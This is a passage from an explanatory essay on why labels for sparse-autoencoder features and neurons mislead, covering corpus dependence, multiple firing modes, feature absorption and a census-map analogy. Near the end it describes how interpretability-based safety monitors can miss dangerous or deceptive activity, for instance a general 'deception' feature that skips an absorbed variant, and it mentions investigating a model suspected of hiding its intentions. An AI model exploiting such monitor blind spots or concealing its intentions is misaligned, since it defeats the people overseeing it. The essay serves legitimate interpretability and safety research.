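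In *SAEExplainer*, He, Zhao and colleagues (2026) ran this second test on labels from Neuronpedia. One feature of Gemma 2 9B had the label "coding syntax and elements related to web development or programming instructions". Its activation was exactly 0 on a sentence written to match the label, about wrapping a button in an HTML template. For a feature of Llama 3.1 8B, GPT-5 had written a label about third-person singular verbs ending in "-s". That feature's activation was also 0 on the sentence "The analyst checks the figures twice before she signs the report" and its continuation.

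He and colleagues had trained their own explainer, rewarding it when text written for its labels made the feature fire. It labeled the Gemma feature as references to the programming language Dart and its libraries, and the Llama feature as film titles containing the word "Hates". Text written for these labels activated both features strongly. Both of the published labels were too broad, although choosing strong examples is supposed to make labels too narrow. An explainer given only fragments of Dart code may reasonably label the feature as programming, because nothing in its sample shows where the feature stops firing.

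The new texts also produced higher activations than the maximums stored in Neuronpedia (135.5 against 80.6 for the Dart feature, and 12.4 against 3.0 for "Hates"). The "strongest" examples in a directory are therefore only the strongest in the corpus its pipeline used.

These two cases were chosen to illustrate the method, but He and colleagues also tested 300 features in each of six layers across three models. For each feature, a language model wrote ten sentences from the label, and a sentence counted as a success if it raised the feature's activation above half of its stored maximum. Neuronpedia's default labels succeeded with 16% to 38% of sentences, depending on the layer. Labels from Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5 succeeded with 19% to 56%, and those from the new explainer with 27% to 58%.

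The threshold of half the maximum is high. In the invented example above, where a strong firing averages 10, every medium firing might count as a failure. Between 38% and 70% of the default labels passed a laxer test, which required only that sentences written to fit the label activate the feature more on average than neutral ones did. The new explainer's advantage may also come partly from naming trigger words. In a comparison of training settings, He and colleagues found that choosing labels more strictly for high activation made the labels worse at describing the feature's effect on the model's output.

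A good score on existing text does not rule out such failures. *Measuring Sparse Autoencoder Feature Sensitivity* (2025) identifies eight features whose labels scored above 0.9 in automatic tests but which did not fire on any of the new passages written to resemble their examples. For three of the eight, the test may be at fault, because the passages began with the text meant to trigger the feature. Other features responded reliably to new text and looked interpretable to a human reader, although their labels had scored 0.6 or less.

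### The interpretability illusion in BERT

The classic demonstration that a label can depend on the corpus, *An Interpretability Illusion for BERT* (Bolukbasi, Pearce and colleagues, 2021), predates SAEs. It studied BERT, a language model that Google released in 2018. The researchers gave BERT about 625,000 sentences from four corpora: questions from the website Quora, two collections of Wikipedia text, and online novels. BERT's final layer represents each sentence as a whole with 768 numbers, and the researchers treated each position in that list of numbers as a neuron.

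The sentences that most strongly activated neuron 221 differed from one dataset to another. In the Quora questions, they asked about the meaning of songs, such as Eric Clapton's "Angel", and someone who saw only these sentences would have labeled it a neuron for song titles. In one of the Wikipedia collections, they began with dates and described events, including a pilot ramming a German bomber in September 1940. In the novels, they described characters taking a document out of a briefcase, a business card out of a pocket and a walkie-talkie out of a coat.

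To test whether neuron 221 was unusual, Bolukbasi and colleagues collected sets of ten sentences and had two people look for a pattern in each. Some sets held the sentences that most strongly activated a randomly chosen neuron. Others held the sentences that most strongly activated a random direction, meaning an arbitrary mixture of all 768 neurons. The rest held random sentences. The annotators knew which corpus each set came from but not whether its sentences were random.

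| Ten sentences from | Number annotated | Both found a pattern | Only one did | Neither did |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| a neuron's strongest | 25 | 80% | 8% | 12% |
| a random direction's strongest | 33 | 82% | 18% | 0% |
| the corpus at random | 29 | 14% | 38% | 48% |

Across the four corpora, each neuron showed 2.5 different patterns on average. The samples are small, and the counts depend on the annotator. One annotator found 23 patterns in 40 directions, and another found 40 patterns in 25 directions. In more than half of the random sets, at least one annotator saw a pattern even though the sets were not selected to contain one.

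Bolukbasi and colleagues explain the illusion by how BERT arranges sentences in its 768-dimensional space. They distinguish three ways in which a concept can appear there:

- A global concept has a direction that works everywhere. If "math" were one, moving along its direction from any starting point would lead to more and more sentences about math.
- A dataset-level concept also has a direction, but the direction works only in the part of the space that one corpus occupies.
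- A local concept is just a cluster. Sentences about math lie close together, but no direction leads steadily toward them.

The four corpora occupy largely separate regions, and a simple linear classifier could tell them apart with high accuracy. Within each region, similar sentences lie close together. The ten sentences furthest along any direction are therefore likely to include near neighbors, which resemble each other whether or not the direction represents anything. In another corpus, the sentences furthest along the same direction come from a different region and resemble each other in a different way.

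Some global concepts do seem to exist. Bolukbasi and colleagues divided each of four corpora into five equal groups by a neuron's activation and counted how often common tokens occurred in each group. Within a single corpus, the token's frequency rose or fell steadily across the groups for 23% to 30% of neuron-token pairs, against 1.7% expected by chance. It did so in all four corpora for 1.9% of pairs. That is far more than would do so in all four by chance, but most of the regularities found in one corpus do not hold across all four.

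Many neurons also shared the sentences that activated them most strongly. One question about a Dr. Dre lyric was among the top ten for 56 neurons, and the 1% of Quora questions that lay furthest from the others filled 48% of all top-ten places. A researcher examining dozens of neurons would therefore often have reread the same odd questions. These outliers did not fully explain the illusion, which persisted after Bolukbasi and colleagues removed them.

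### Why the random directions matter most

People found patterns in the strongest sentences for random directions as often as in those for neurons, even though nothing in BERT's training picked out these directions. This result is harder to dismiss than neuron 221's changing patterns because it concerns the method of reading top examples. Neuron 221 could be a mixed neuron, whose patterns would be expected to change.

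Finding a pattern in a neuron's top examples gives practically no reason to think that the neuron is a special unit, because patterns are about as common for random directions (82%) as for neurons (80%). Comparing neurons with random sentences, where patterns are much rarer (14%), makes the evidence look stronger than it is. Random sentences are the wrong baseline because they don't lie at the edge of the space where neighbors resemble each other.

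BERT's neurons may still be meaningful. A random direction overlaps a little with many real ones, so its examples may reflect real structure in the model. But even if ten sentences have something in common, the unit may not represent it.

Paulo and colleagues applied the same control to SAEs. They compared the features of a trained SAE with those of an SAE with random weights, using descriptions of each feature's effect on the model's output. The trained features scored significantly higher, especially under strong interventions. This is better evidence that the features are real units than any number of coherent top examples, though it concerns the features' effects on the output, not the labels that explainers write from inputs.

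### SAE features in other languages and corpora

SAE features are supposed to mix fewer concepts than neurons do, and some keep their meaning across very different inputs. Templeton and colleagues found many features that respond to the same concept in several languages. Their Golden Gate Bridge feature also fires on relevant images, even though they trained the SAE only on text.

*How Far Do Auto-Interpretation Labels Generalize* measures how often such labels fail to generalize, using 300 sentences in English, Russian and Serbian. Serbian is written in both Latin and Cyrillic, and software can convert one script into the other without changing a word, so the script can be varied on its own. The paper tests features of Gemma 3 27B that fired on both an English sentence and its Russian paraphrase, and whose Neuronpedia label described the content of a text. If the label is right, such a feature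 should also fire on the other versions of the sentence. The table shows how often these features did not fire on those versions.

| Layer | English paraphrase | Russian original | Serbian, Latin | Serbian, Cyrillic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 16 | 14.8% | 16.6% | 20.8% | 21.3% |
| 31 | 9.2% | 13.7% | 20.4% | 22.6% |
| 40 | 9.1% | 15.6% | 22.2% | 25.9% |
| 53 | 7.3% | 15.4% | 25.6% | 34.6% |

At layer 53, the features missed Serbian text about four times as often as reworded English. One feature labeled "political leaders" fired on three versions of a sentence about Hu encouraging developing countries but not on the version in Cyrillic Serbian. The order of the columns matches how common each form probably is in the model's training data, although this is a conjecture. Labels from two explainers gave nearly the same results, which suggests that the misses come from the features' limited range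 rather than the labels' wording.

The fourfold gap probably overstates the problem. Features had to fire on the English and Russian versions to enter the test, which favored those languages, so the paper describes its cross-language figures as upper bounds. The comparison between the two Serbian alphabets does not have this bias. The experiment also recorded activity only at the last token of each sentence, so a feature that "missed" a sentence may have fired earlier in it. A miss shows only that the label covers less than it seems to, and is not evidence that the feature means something different when it does fire in Serbian.

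Feature 14018 appeared to change meaning in this way in a small experiment with Gemma 2 2B. The experiment used 200 harmful requests, each in a plain version and a version designed to get around the model's safeguards, and translated them into Japanese, Dutch and Spanish. The feature was associated with refusal in English (coefficient +0.98, p = 0.014) but with compliance in Japanese (−0.79, p = 0.999). The English result is weak evidence, because one or two in every hundred unrelated features would do as well by chance, and the search covered about 16,000 features. The test was only for a positive link with refusal, so the Japanese p-value corresponds to about 0.001 for a negative link. That result is harder to attribute to chance, but the feature was picked as an example after the search.

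Many other features also reportedly lost their link with refusal outside English, but they were selected because they were significant in English. Features selected that way will look weaker in any new data, even if nothing about them has changed. Nobody checked the translations, and a language model used only the first 30 tokens of each answer to classify it as a refusal or not. One commenter suggested that polite preliminaries might fill those tokens in a Japanese refusal. The experiment therefore doesn't establish a sign flip between languages, although one is possible.

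For changes between corpora, the closest SAE counterpart to the BERT study is van der Ben, Roch and colleagues (2026), in *Building Fast, Evaluating Slow*. They labeled and scored the same features on four corpora: the Pile (a large mixture of sources), C4 (general web text), Wikipedia, and code from GitHub. For the model Pythia-160M, the average detection score hardly moved, staying between 0.66 and 0.69. The scores of individual features moved a great deal. To measure this, van der Ben and colleagues used the intraclass correlation,

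$$\text{ICC} = \frac{\sigma^2_{\text{between}}}{\sigma^2_{\text{between}} + \sigma^2_{\text{within}}}$$

which is the share of the variance in scores that comes from lasting differences between features. It is 1 if every feature keeps its score from corpus to corpus, and they treat anything under 0.5 as poor. For detection it was 0.15 in Pythia-160M and 0.41 in the larger Apertus-8B.

When van der Ben and colleagues stayed within one corpus and drew a different random set of firing examples, the figures were 0.18 and 0.07. A new draw was about as disruptive as a new corpus in one model and more disruptive in the other, so the cross-corpus figures are weak evidence that the features mean different things in different corpora. Van der Ben and colleagues acknowledge that some features may really be specific to code or to encyclopedia articles, but these scores are too noisy to show which ones.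 Small samples contribute to this noise, since the same feature can get a good label or a bad one depending on which examples the explainer and the judge are given.

### Would broader corpora and stronger firings solve the problem?

Many researchers would accept these findings but think the problem is simple to fix by drawing examples from a broad mixture of texts and applying the label only to strong activations.

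The case for relying on strong firings is fairly good. Templeton and colleagues acknowledge that weak firings are less specific but argue that the strongest matter most. There is some evidence for this from neurons. *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability* (testingthewaters, 2026) cites a finding by researchers at Goodfire that removing the weakest 92% of neuron activations raised a model's loss by only 2.9%. If weak firings do little, a label that is wrong about them may still describe most of what the feature does. But an investigator who has to explain a particular weak firing can only treat the label as unreliable in that case.

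Using a broader corpus is also a reasonable precaution. Bolukbasi and colleagues recommended testing interpretations on several datasets, and Neo, Cohen and Barez (2024), in *Interpreting Context Look-ups in Transformers*, chose the Pile because its mixture of code, books and academic writing would show how neurons behave in different contexts. *How Far Do Auto-Interpretation Labels Generalize* suggests giving explainers examples from several languages, but does not test this. However, Paulo and colleagues found that scores differed little between examples from the SAE's own training data and examples from another dataset. This is reassuring about the average label, but the results of van der Ben and colleagues show that individual features can change greatly while the average stays steady.

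The two remedies can also work against each other. Neo and colleagues ran 10,000 prompts from the Pile through their models but kept only the 20 that activated each neuron most, which doesn't ensure that the 20 come from different sources. Results from BERT suggest that they often might not. When Bolukbasi and colleagues compared the top-ten activations of the same neuron in two corpora, the ranges overlapped in only 38% of cases. In the other 62%, all ten of the top sentences from one corpus activated the neuron more strongly than any sentence from the other, so taking the top ten from the merged corpora would have produced the same examples as using one corpus alone. A broad corpus helps only if the pipeline takes some examples from each part of it.

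Even a well-mixed corpus covers only the kinds of text its compilers chose to include. testingthewaters asks which texts Goodfire's results are based on and lists several kinds on which interpretations should be tested, including gibberish, system prompts, jailbreaks, and sequences with a new pattern that the model has to learn from context. Safety investigators often have to work with such text, and a label written from ordinary web pages is based on little evidence of how the feature behaves there.

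## Features that fire for several different reasons

A feature may fire for several distinct reasons, so its label can be wrong about a particular firing even when the explainer has seen a fair sample of all the firings. An appendix to the neuron study by Tigges and colleagues describes a neuron that fires mainly for Colorado and, in rare cases, for tornadoes. "Colorado" is a good label for this neuron, but anyone who applies it to one of the tornado firings commits the ecological fallacy in the strict sense.

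### How a feature comes to have several modes

A neuron can respond to more than one feature for several reasons. One is superposition. Another is that loss is lower when a single neuron covers two situations, as Bricken and colleagues found. The research note *suerposition is not just neuron polysemanticity* [sic] adds others. For example, a network might store its features at exact right angles to each other, without superposition, but in directions that don't line up with its neurons. Each neuron would then respond to several features.

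SAE features can be mixed because a dictionary has a fixed size. Suppose two equally common patterns have directions of length 1 at an angle $\theta$, and the dictionary has only one feature left for both. If the feature represents one pattern perfectly and never fires for the other, the squared error over one example of each is 1. If its direction lies halfway between them and it fires for both, the error is

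$$2\sin^2(\theta/2) = 1-\cos\theta$$

which is below 1 whenever the angle is less than 90 degrees. At 60 degrees it is 0.5. This simple calculation ignores the sparsity penalty, but it shows why training may prefer a shared feature to a missing one. If one pattern is more common, the best shared direction tilts toward it. A larger dictionary could give each pattern its own feature, although larger dictionaries have problems of their own, such as absorption, in which a specific feature takes over some of a general feature's firings.

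### Why the label describes the largest mode

Suppose that 98% of the Colorado neuron's firings come from the Colorado mode and 2% from the tornado mode (these proportions are invented). A random sample of 40 firings given to an explainer will contain no tornado firings 45% of the time and exactly one 36% of the time. Paulo and colleagues' instructions allow the explainer to leave out odd examples, so a single tornado firing would probably not affect the label. If the tornado firings are also weaker than the Colorado ones, an explainer given only the strongest examples will receive none of them.

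The detection score hardly changes either. A test with 100 firing texts and 100 non-firing texts would contain about two from the tornado mode. A label that misses both but is right on the other 198 scores 0.99, even though it is wrong for every tornado firing.

If the modes are closer in size, the explainer may list both or choose a phrase broad enough to cover them. In *NeuronScope*, Liu, Miao and colleagues (2026) object that methods limited to a single description produce "vague generalizations". Such a label may be true of every firing but give the reader little information about any of them.

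### Methods that look for several modes

NeuronScope uses several language-model agents to describe each of a neuron's modes separately. GPT-4o reads the texts that activate the neuron most strongly and drafts explanations that keep every plausible pattern. It then splits the drafts into single conditions, each written as "This neuron activates when ...". Another model converts these sentences into vectors, with similar meanings close together, and a clustering algorithm groups them. Each group counts as one mode, and the sentence nearest its center becomes the first description of that mode. GPT-4o then revises the description in up to five rounds, writing eight candidates per round. A smaller language model predicts the neuron's activations from each candidate, and NeuronScope keeps the one whose predictions correlate best with the real activations on held-out text.

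Liu and colleagues studied 200 neurons in each of four layers of three models. They found an average of 4.5 to 5.5 modes per neuron in Llama 3.1 8B, depending on the layer, and 2.2 to 2.5 in Gemma 2 2B and Qwen3-4B. The correlation was about 0.05 to 0.10 higher for NeuronScope with revision than without it, for example 0.508 compared with 0.453 in layer 5 of Llama. This comparison doesn't test whether several descriptions predict a neuron's activity better than one.

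The number of modes is also hard to interpret. Liu and colleagues chose the neurons that fired most often in each layer, which may well have more modes than typical neurons. NeuronScope also groups sentences that GPT-4o wrote rather than the texts themselves, so the count depends partly on how many ways GPT-4o described the same thing. For one Llama neuron, an earlier method gave a single label about US cities such as Corvallis, Fort Collins and Rolla, often near the name of a university. NeuronScope gave three descriptions: the token "Rolla", towns linked to notable institutions, and towns anywhere in the world. Each description is broader than the one before, so they look more like three guesses about one pattern than three modes.

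Patterns can also be lost between the drafts and the final descriptions. The drafts for another neuron begin with words such as "Calculate" and "Compute", but none of its six final descriptions mentions calculation. NeuronScope also doesn't assign individual firings to modes, so it can't estimate what share of the firings each mode accounts for. Someone would need that estimate to decide how far to trust the main label.

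Han and colleagues corrected the label about "n't" contractions with SAGE, a method that tests explanations by experiment. GPT-5 reads a feature's ten strongest examples and proposes four explanations. For each one, it writes a sentence that should activate the feature if the explanation is right, and SAGE measures the activation. GPT-5 then accepts the explanation, refines it if the match was partial, or rejects it after repeated failures. When a result contradicts the explanation outright, GPT-5 can also keep the explanation for now and write a different test sentence to find out why. If several explanations pass and don't overlap, the feature gets several descriptions.

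This process often makes a single label more precise. Neuronpedia described one feature of Gemma 2 2B as responding to mentions of multithreading synchronization, especially locks. SAGE confirmed that it fires on locks in Python, C++ and Java code but found that it stays at its baseline on "He turned the lock on the door". For a feature of Qwen3-4B, however, SAGE produced two descriptions, one for the common noun "amnesty" and one for a small set of words including "Darmstadt", "hamstring" and "Armstrong".

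Han and colleagues compared SAGE with Neuronpedia's method on 10 random features from each of twelve layers, four in each of three models, using GPT-5 for both methods. The first test, which He and colleagues also used, checks whether sentences written from a label raise the feature above half of its maximum. The average success rate was 0.59 for SAGE and 0.30 for Neuronpedia, and the largest relative gain, 458%, was a rise from 0.12 to 0.67. The second test used the labels to predict activations on existing text. The average correlation was 0.71 for SAGE and 0.64 for Neuronpedia, with no gain in one layer.

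SAGE refines its explanations by writing sentences and checking whether they activate the feature, so it unsurprisingly does best on a test of the same kind. The improvement is modest for prediction on existing text, which is closer to a test of whether the descriptions cover all of a feature's modes. Both methods also start from the examples that activate the feature most strongly. Even if SAGE's ten examples were a random sample, they would have an 82% chance of missing a mode that accounts for 2% of the firings.

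### Evidence that one label is often enough

Tigges and colleagues looked for modes in a way that depends less on how anyone describes the texts. They studied Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, a mixture-of-experts model. Each of its layers has many small MLP blocks called experts, and a router sends each token to only a few of them. When a neuron fired, they traced which earlier neurons drove the activation and which later neurons used the output. They then grouped firings with similar circuits. Most neurons had either a single mode or one with far more causal effect than the others. The remaining neurons had only a few important modes. Tigges and colleagues accept that some neurons are genuinely polysemantic.

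Their conclusion applies mainly to strong firings. Switching off the weakest 92.2% of the experts' neuron activations raised the loss by only 2.9%, and most of a neuron's influence came from the top and bottom 3% of its range. Within those extremes, the descriptions did well on a harder test than telling firing passages from random text, in which a judge used each description to simulate the neuron's activity token by token. The simulated activity repaired 73% of the repairable damage from switching the neuron off.

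The 2.9% is an average over tokens, though, so it could mean slightly worse predictions everywhere, or a doubled loss on about one token in 34 and no change on the others. Serious damage to rare uses can barely change the average. If only one token in 1,000 depended on a rare mode, doubling the loss on those tokens would raise the average by about 0.1%.

The rule used by Tigges and colleagues keeps about 7.8% of the neurons in the chosen experts. But inneratom-ai points out that they left the model's shared expert, which is active on every token, untouched. Counting the shared expert raises the share of active neurons kept to about 18%. Dense models, which have no router and use every neuron on every token, seem to need more. To stay within the same 2.9% rise in loss, models in the dense Gemma 3 family had to keep between 21.5% and 37.9% of their neurons, with the larger models needing the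 smaller share.

The essay that preceded the study, written by its coauthor Cammarata, estimates that roughly 90% of neuron poles in Qwen3-32B have one main job, about 7% have two related jobs, and 2% to 4% are not yet understood. In 2023, an OpenAI project that Cammarata started found only about 1.7% of neurons interpretable, even by its most generous measure. Cammarata attributes the difference to better tools and more modern models. The standard for success also changed, so the two figures don't show how much each change contributed.

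The essay describes its figures as preliminary and dependent on where one sets the threshold for weak activations and what one counts as one thing. Even if the figures are right, a neuron with one main job can still fire on things its label doesn't fit. A neuron for the *Titanic* also fires weakly on stories of other voyages and on steam engines. Cammarata counts these as related offshoots, which is reasonable for a claim about how networks are organized, but the label "Titanic" will still mislead someone who reads it beside a firing on a steam engine.

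Several researchers have objected to the essay, according to *Goodfire researcher's 26,000-word post claims AI models may be easier to understand* (2026), which summarizes coverage in MIT Technology Review. Chris Potts of Stanford called it little more than a hunch. Jacob Hilton of the Alignment Research Center estimated that people understand less than 0.01% of a leading model's workings. Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind found the work interesting but did not think it significantly changed the big picture. Cammarata acknowledged that how much combinations of neurons matter is still an open question. This also limits the reassurance about labels, because a concept spread over many neurons could be missing from all of their labels.

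Mixture-of-experts models may be unusually easy to interpret. *The Expert Strikes Back* (Herbst, Lee and Wermter, 2026) compared expert neurons with neurons in dense models by training probes that could use only a few neurons at a time. The expert neurons were consistently less polysemantic, and the gap widened as the router sent each token to a smaller share of the experts. Cammarata, by contrast, reports that the two kinds of model look roughly similar.

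inneratom-ai suggests that the router does much of the sorting. In two mixture-of-experts models, neurons looked selective only on the tokens that the router sent them. When inneratom-ai grouped the same tokens with an ordinary clustering algorithm instead of the router, the neurons looked almost as selective. If so, part of the apparent cleanness comes from the choice of tokens on which researchers examine a neuron. inneratom-ai has not run this check on Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, where the choice of expert depends much less on which token it is, so the same may not hold there.

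Evidence about neurons may not apply to SAE features either. Many SAEs work on the residual stream, the vector for each token to which every layer adds its output. Linsefors (2026), in *I don’t expect superposition in transformer MLP neurons*, argues that models compress extra features into the residual stream, where the need for space is greater, but not into MLP neurons, because doing both would cause too much interference. If so, neurons could be fairly clean even though the activity these SAEs must separate is heavily mixed.

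### What counts as one concept

The number of modes a neuron has depends on how one groups its firings. Most labeling methods group texts by what they are about. Tigges and colleagues group firings by their computational role and treat the similarity of the texts as secondary. They note that a neuron's responses may seem unrelated until one understands the computation those responses support.

Shone and Dunlap found a neuron for "John" whose number of modes depends on how its activations are grouped. Grouping by text gives two modes, one for the password cracker and one for the Gospel writer, while grouping by output gives only one, because the neuron adds "John" in both cases. Shone and Dunlap also found that neurons rarely add two unrelated concepts at once, but this finding is about outputs, so a neuron could still fire on many unrelated kinds of text.

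Ayonrinde and Lindsey (2026), in *Circuits Updates*, read outputs with the J-lens, which translates a direction inside the model into words by estimating how small changes in that direction would affect what the model goes on to produce. They explain that the J-lens averages these effects over many token positions, weighting all of them equally, and that some positions add a lot of noise. They got better readings by first clustering the activations, estimating the effects separately in each cluster, and giving little weight to the clusters that gave poor readings. The result is still a single translation for each layer, applied to every context.

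Cammarata attributes most of the remaining mixture to "recursive generalization", in which a neuron develops new responses from old ones during training. One neuron began by detecting the letters "iy", came to respond to "diy" as well, and eventually responded to "do it yourself", where those two letters never occur together. Someone who saw only the finished neuron might count two unrelated modes, although its training history shows one continuous development. Cammarata also revisited a well-known neuron in an image model that responds to both cats and cars, and now attributes both responses to a V shape that cats and cars share.

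A common factor is easy to invent after the fact, because almost any two things have something in common. Colorado and "tornado" both end in "-ado", and Colorado also has tornadoes, so one could explain the pairing by spelling or by weather, and either explanation might be wrong. A better test is whether the proposed factor predicts new firings. If the image neuron detects a V shape, it should respond to one that belongs to neither a cat nor a car. The letters m, s and t, in that order, fail this test as an explanation of the two modes of SAGE's "amnesty" feature. They appear in "amnesty", "Darmstadt", "hamstring" and "Armstrong", but also in "hamster" and "Amsterdam", which SAGE's description lists among the near misses on which the feature does not fire.

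Cammarata doubts that much depends on the exact count and thinks it matters more why things share a neuron. A reader needs a label that names what the firings share. "Adds the name John" describes both the password-cracker firing and the Gospel firing, whereas "password-cracking software" describes only the first. Grouping by computational role therefore reduces the ecological fallacy only if the label describes that role, and the labels in public directories mostly describe texts.

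### When a rare mode matters

A rare mode does little harm if people apply the label to the same mixture of text as the corpus used to write it. With the invented proportions above, someone who uses the Colorado neuron to estimate how often a general web corpus mentions Colorado will overcount by about 2%.

The error grows when the mixture changes. Suppose the same person moves to a collection of storm reports, in which text about tornadoes is 100 times as common, relative to text about Colorado, as it was in the original corpus. If each mode is as sensitive as before, the ratio of tornado firings to Colorado firings becomes

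$$\frac{2}{98}\times 100 \approx 2$$

so about two thirds of the firings now come from the rare mode, and the label is right for only a third of them.

Researchers often develop safety monitors on collections with plenty of harmful text and then run them on ordinary traffic. A neuron might fire for instructions on making explosives and occasionally for descriptions of firework displays. Suppose 98% of its firings in the development data are about explosives. If explosives are 1,000 times rarer relative to fireworks in ordinary traffic, the ratio of real to false alarms drops from 49 to 0.049, so only about 5% of alarms are real. The neuron hasn't changed, and its label may still be the best short description of what it does.

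These false alarms waste time, but a reviewer who reads the text can dismiss them. A rare mode can do more damage when it is the dangerous one. An auditor who searches the labels for dangerous topics will never open a neuron labeled "firework displays", even if explosives account for 2% of its firings. Shone and Dunlap chose their neurons for detecting harmful text partly by looking at the passages that activated each neuron most and at what the neuron adds to the output, which gives more chances of finding such a mode than the label alone. A classifier trained on labeled examples of harmful text avoids the problem because it doesn't depend on neuron descriptions.

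testingthewaters proposes asking whether an interpretation is more informative than reading the prompt. Reading the prompt helps only when the text shows what the model is doing. In the storm reports, a reader would quickly see from the prompt that the label is wrong. But an investigator who suspects a model of hiding its intentions needs the label because the text looks innocent. The text then doesn't show which mode made the feature fire, so the investigator would have to trace the circuit behind the firing or use a method that describes single activations.

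## How dictionary size changes what a label covers

The problems described so far arise even when the features are fixed. But researchers choose how many features a dictionary has, and dictionaries of different sizes group the same activity differently. A label that fits a feature in one dictionary may cover more or less in another. Geographers have a similar problem, because their statistics describe areas whose boundaries somebody chose.

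### Merged and redrawn map areas

The modifiable areal unit problem is that merging or redrawing the areas people live in changes the statistics about them, even though the people are the same. Wong (2004), in *The Modifiable Areal Unit Problem (MAUP)*, separates it into a scale effect and a zoning effect. The scale effect comes from merging small areas into larger ones, or dividing large ones, so that one set nests inside the other. The zoning effect comes from drawing different boundaries while keeping the number of areas about the same.

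Data from the 2000 census for Washington, D.C. show both the scale effect and the zoning effect. The correlation between the number of white residents and the number of elderly residents was 0.28 across the city's 433 block groups and 0.32 across the 188 census tracts that contain them. The average non-white share was 72% across tracts and 56% across the 27 zip code areas, compared with 69% for the whole city. Wong treats the gap between tracts and zip codes as a zoning effect, but scale probably contributes too, since there are far fewer zip codes.

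In the best-known demonstration, from 1979, Openshaw and Taylor correlated the Republican share of the vote with the share of elderly residents across Iowa's 99 counties and got 0.35. They then merged the counties into larger zones in thousands of random ways and recalculated the correlation each time. In *The Effect of Aggregation on Bivariate Statistics*, Reynolds (1998) repeated the exercise with artificial data matched to the Iowa counties and got similar results. He used 1,000 random arrangements for each number of zones. The table shows one of the most extreme series.

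| Number of zones | Mean correlation | Lowest | Highest |
|---|---|---|---|
| 99 (the counties) | 0.35 | | |
| 45 | 0.32 | 0.15 | 0.49 |
| 30 | 0.29 | 0.00 | 0.53 |
| 20 | 0.27 | −0.26 | 0.62 |
| 10 | 0.22 | −0.76 | 0.90 |

With ten zones, someone could make the two traits look closely linked or strongly opposed just by choosing the boundaries, but such extreme maps were rare. The standard deviation at ten zones was 0.26, so about two thirds of the arrangements gave a correlation between −0.04 and 0.48.

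When the boundaries change, no resident moves, and the correlation across individual residents stays the same. In the equation for Robinson's data, new boundaries only change how much of the covariance falls between groups rather than within them.

### Choosing the size of a dictionary

If firings correspond to people and features to areas, a dictionary corresponds to a map. Training a larger dictionary on the same model is like switching to smaller areas, and training another dictionary of the same size from a different random starting point is like redrawing the boundaries. The papers discussed here don't make this comparison, although *A is for Absorption* (Chanin, Wilken-Smith and colleagues, 2024) calls some features "gerrymandered". The researcher also chooses the sparsity, which determines how many features are active on a token. A census map has no equivalent, because each person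 lives in exactly one area.

As a dictionary grows, several narrower features often replace a broad one. Researchers call this feature splitting. Bricken and colleagues found a feature for base64 (a way of writing arbitrary data as letters and digits) that became three in a larger dictionary, one for letters, one for digits and one for encoded text. In a dictionary for Gemma 2 2B, Chanin and colleagues found one feature for tokens that start with a lowercase "l" and another for those that start with a capital "L". To find such splits, they train a classifier on one feature and then add another. If the second feature clearly improves the classifier, the two probably share a concept. Sparser dictionaries had more splits by this test.

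Splitting a feature does little harm to labels when the narrower features together cover everything the broad one did. "Base64" and "digits in base64" can both be true of the same firing. But splitting does affect counts. Someone counting a model's base64 features could find one in a small dictionary and three in a larger one, even though the model is the same. Several features in a large dictionary may even end up with the same label.

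### A feature for S that skips "short"

Absorption is more troublesome than splitting because it leaves gaps in the broad feature. Chanin and colleagues studied it with a task whose answers are known, naming the first letter of a word. They gave Gemma 2 2B some worked examples followed by a new word, and recorded the model's activity on that word. They trained a linear probe for each of the 26 letters on 80% of the words and kept the rest for testing. For each letter, they then chose the SAE feature whose encoder direction was closest to the probe's. Because anyone can check how a word is spelled, they could calculate exactly how well each feature tracked its letter:

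$$\text{precision} = \frac{\text{firings on words that start with S}}{\text{all firings}} \qquad \text{recall} = \frac{\text{firings on words that start with S}}{\text{all words that start with S}}$$

The dictionaries came from Gemma Scope, a public collection from Google DeepMind, and had about 16,000 or 65,000 features each. None of them matched the probes. Dictionaries with few active features per token tended to have high precision and low recall, and dictionaries with many tended to have the reverse.

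Feature 6510 looked like a good detector of words that start with S, with an F1 score of 0.81 (F1 combines precision and recall, and its maximum is 1). But it didn't fire on "short", even though the probe detected the S and the model could name it. Feature 1085 did fire on "short". It responds to variants of that word, such as "SHORT", so "short" would be the obvious label. But its direction also points slightly toward the probe's S direction, with a cosine similarity of 0.12 (1 means the same direction, and 0 means a right angle). That is about a fifth of the similarity for feature 6510, but feature 1085 fires about five times as strongly, so it adds roughly as much of the S direction.

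Chanin and colleagues then switched features off to see which ones the model relied on. For "short", switching off feature 1085 affected the model's preference for the letter S far more than switching off any other feature. After they removed the S component from feature 1085's direction, switching the feature off no longer had a significant effect. The "short" feature had therefore absorbed the first-letter information.

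Training for sparsity favors this arrangement when one pattern always comes with another. Suppose that a model represents words starting with S by a direction $p$ and adds a direction $c$ for "short", and that the two directions have length 1 and are at right angles. With a separate feature for each direction, both features must fire on "short" at strength 1, and the sparsity penalty is $2\lambda$. But the "short" feature could instead take the combined direction and fire alone:

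$$p + c = \sqrt{2}\cdot\frac{p+c}{\sqrt{2}}$$

Its strength is then $\sqrt{2}$ and the penalty is about $1.41\lambda$. The reconstruction is perfect either way, so absorption lowers the loss by $0.59\lambda$ every time "short" occurs. The encoder can keep the S feature inactive on "short" by giving it a negative weight on $c$, which doesn't affect other words. If $c$ sometimes occurred without $p$, the combined direction would reconstruct those cases badly, which would offset the reduction.

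Chanin and colleagues confirmed the explanation in a simulation with four known features. When the four occurred independently, the SAE recovered all of them. When one occurred only together with another, the SAE's version of the broader feature stopped firing whenever the narrower one was present. In language models, they found absorption in all of the hundreds of SAEs they tested, and it was more common in larger and sparser dictionaries. Their measure probably undercounts absorption, because it counts only cases where the main feature does not fire at all and a single other feature takes its place. The language-model results concern only spelling, but the same incentive exists for any broad pattern that contains narrower ones.

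An explainer that saw the strongest examples of feature 6510 would probably write "words starting with S". Those examples wouldn't reveal the exception, though the explainer might notice an unmarked "short" near a marked word. Such a label can correctly describe the feature's firings and still mislead a reader about what it means when the feature doesn't fire. The mistake is like assuming that statistics for South Africa include Lesotho, a separate country that lies entirely inside it. It isn't strictly the ecological fallacy, since there is no firing to misdescribe.

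If a common kind of deception has its own feature, a general "deception" feature may not activate on it, so a monitor that relies on the general feature could miss it. The label "short" for feature 1085 is also incomplete, because switching the feature off to study the word's meaning would disrupt the model's information about its spelling too.

### The case against canonical units

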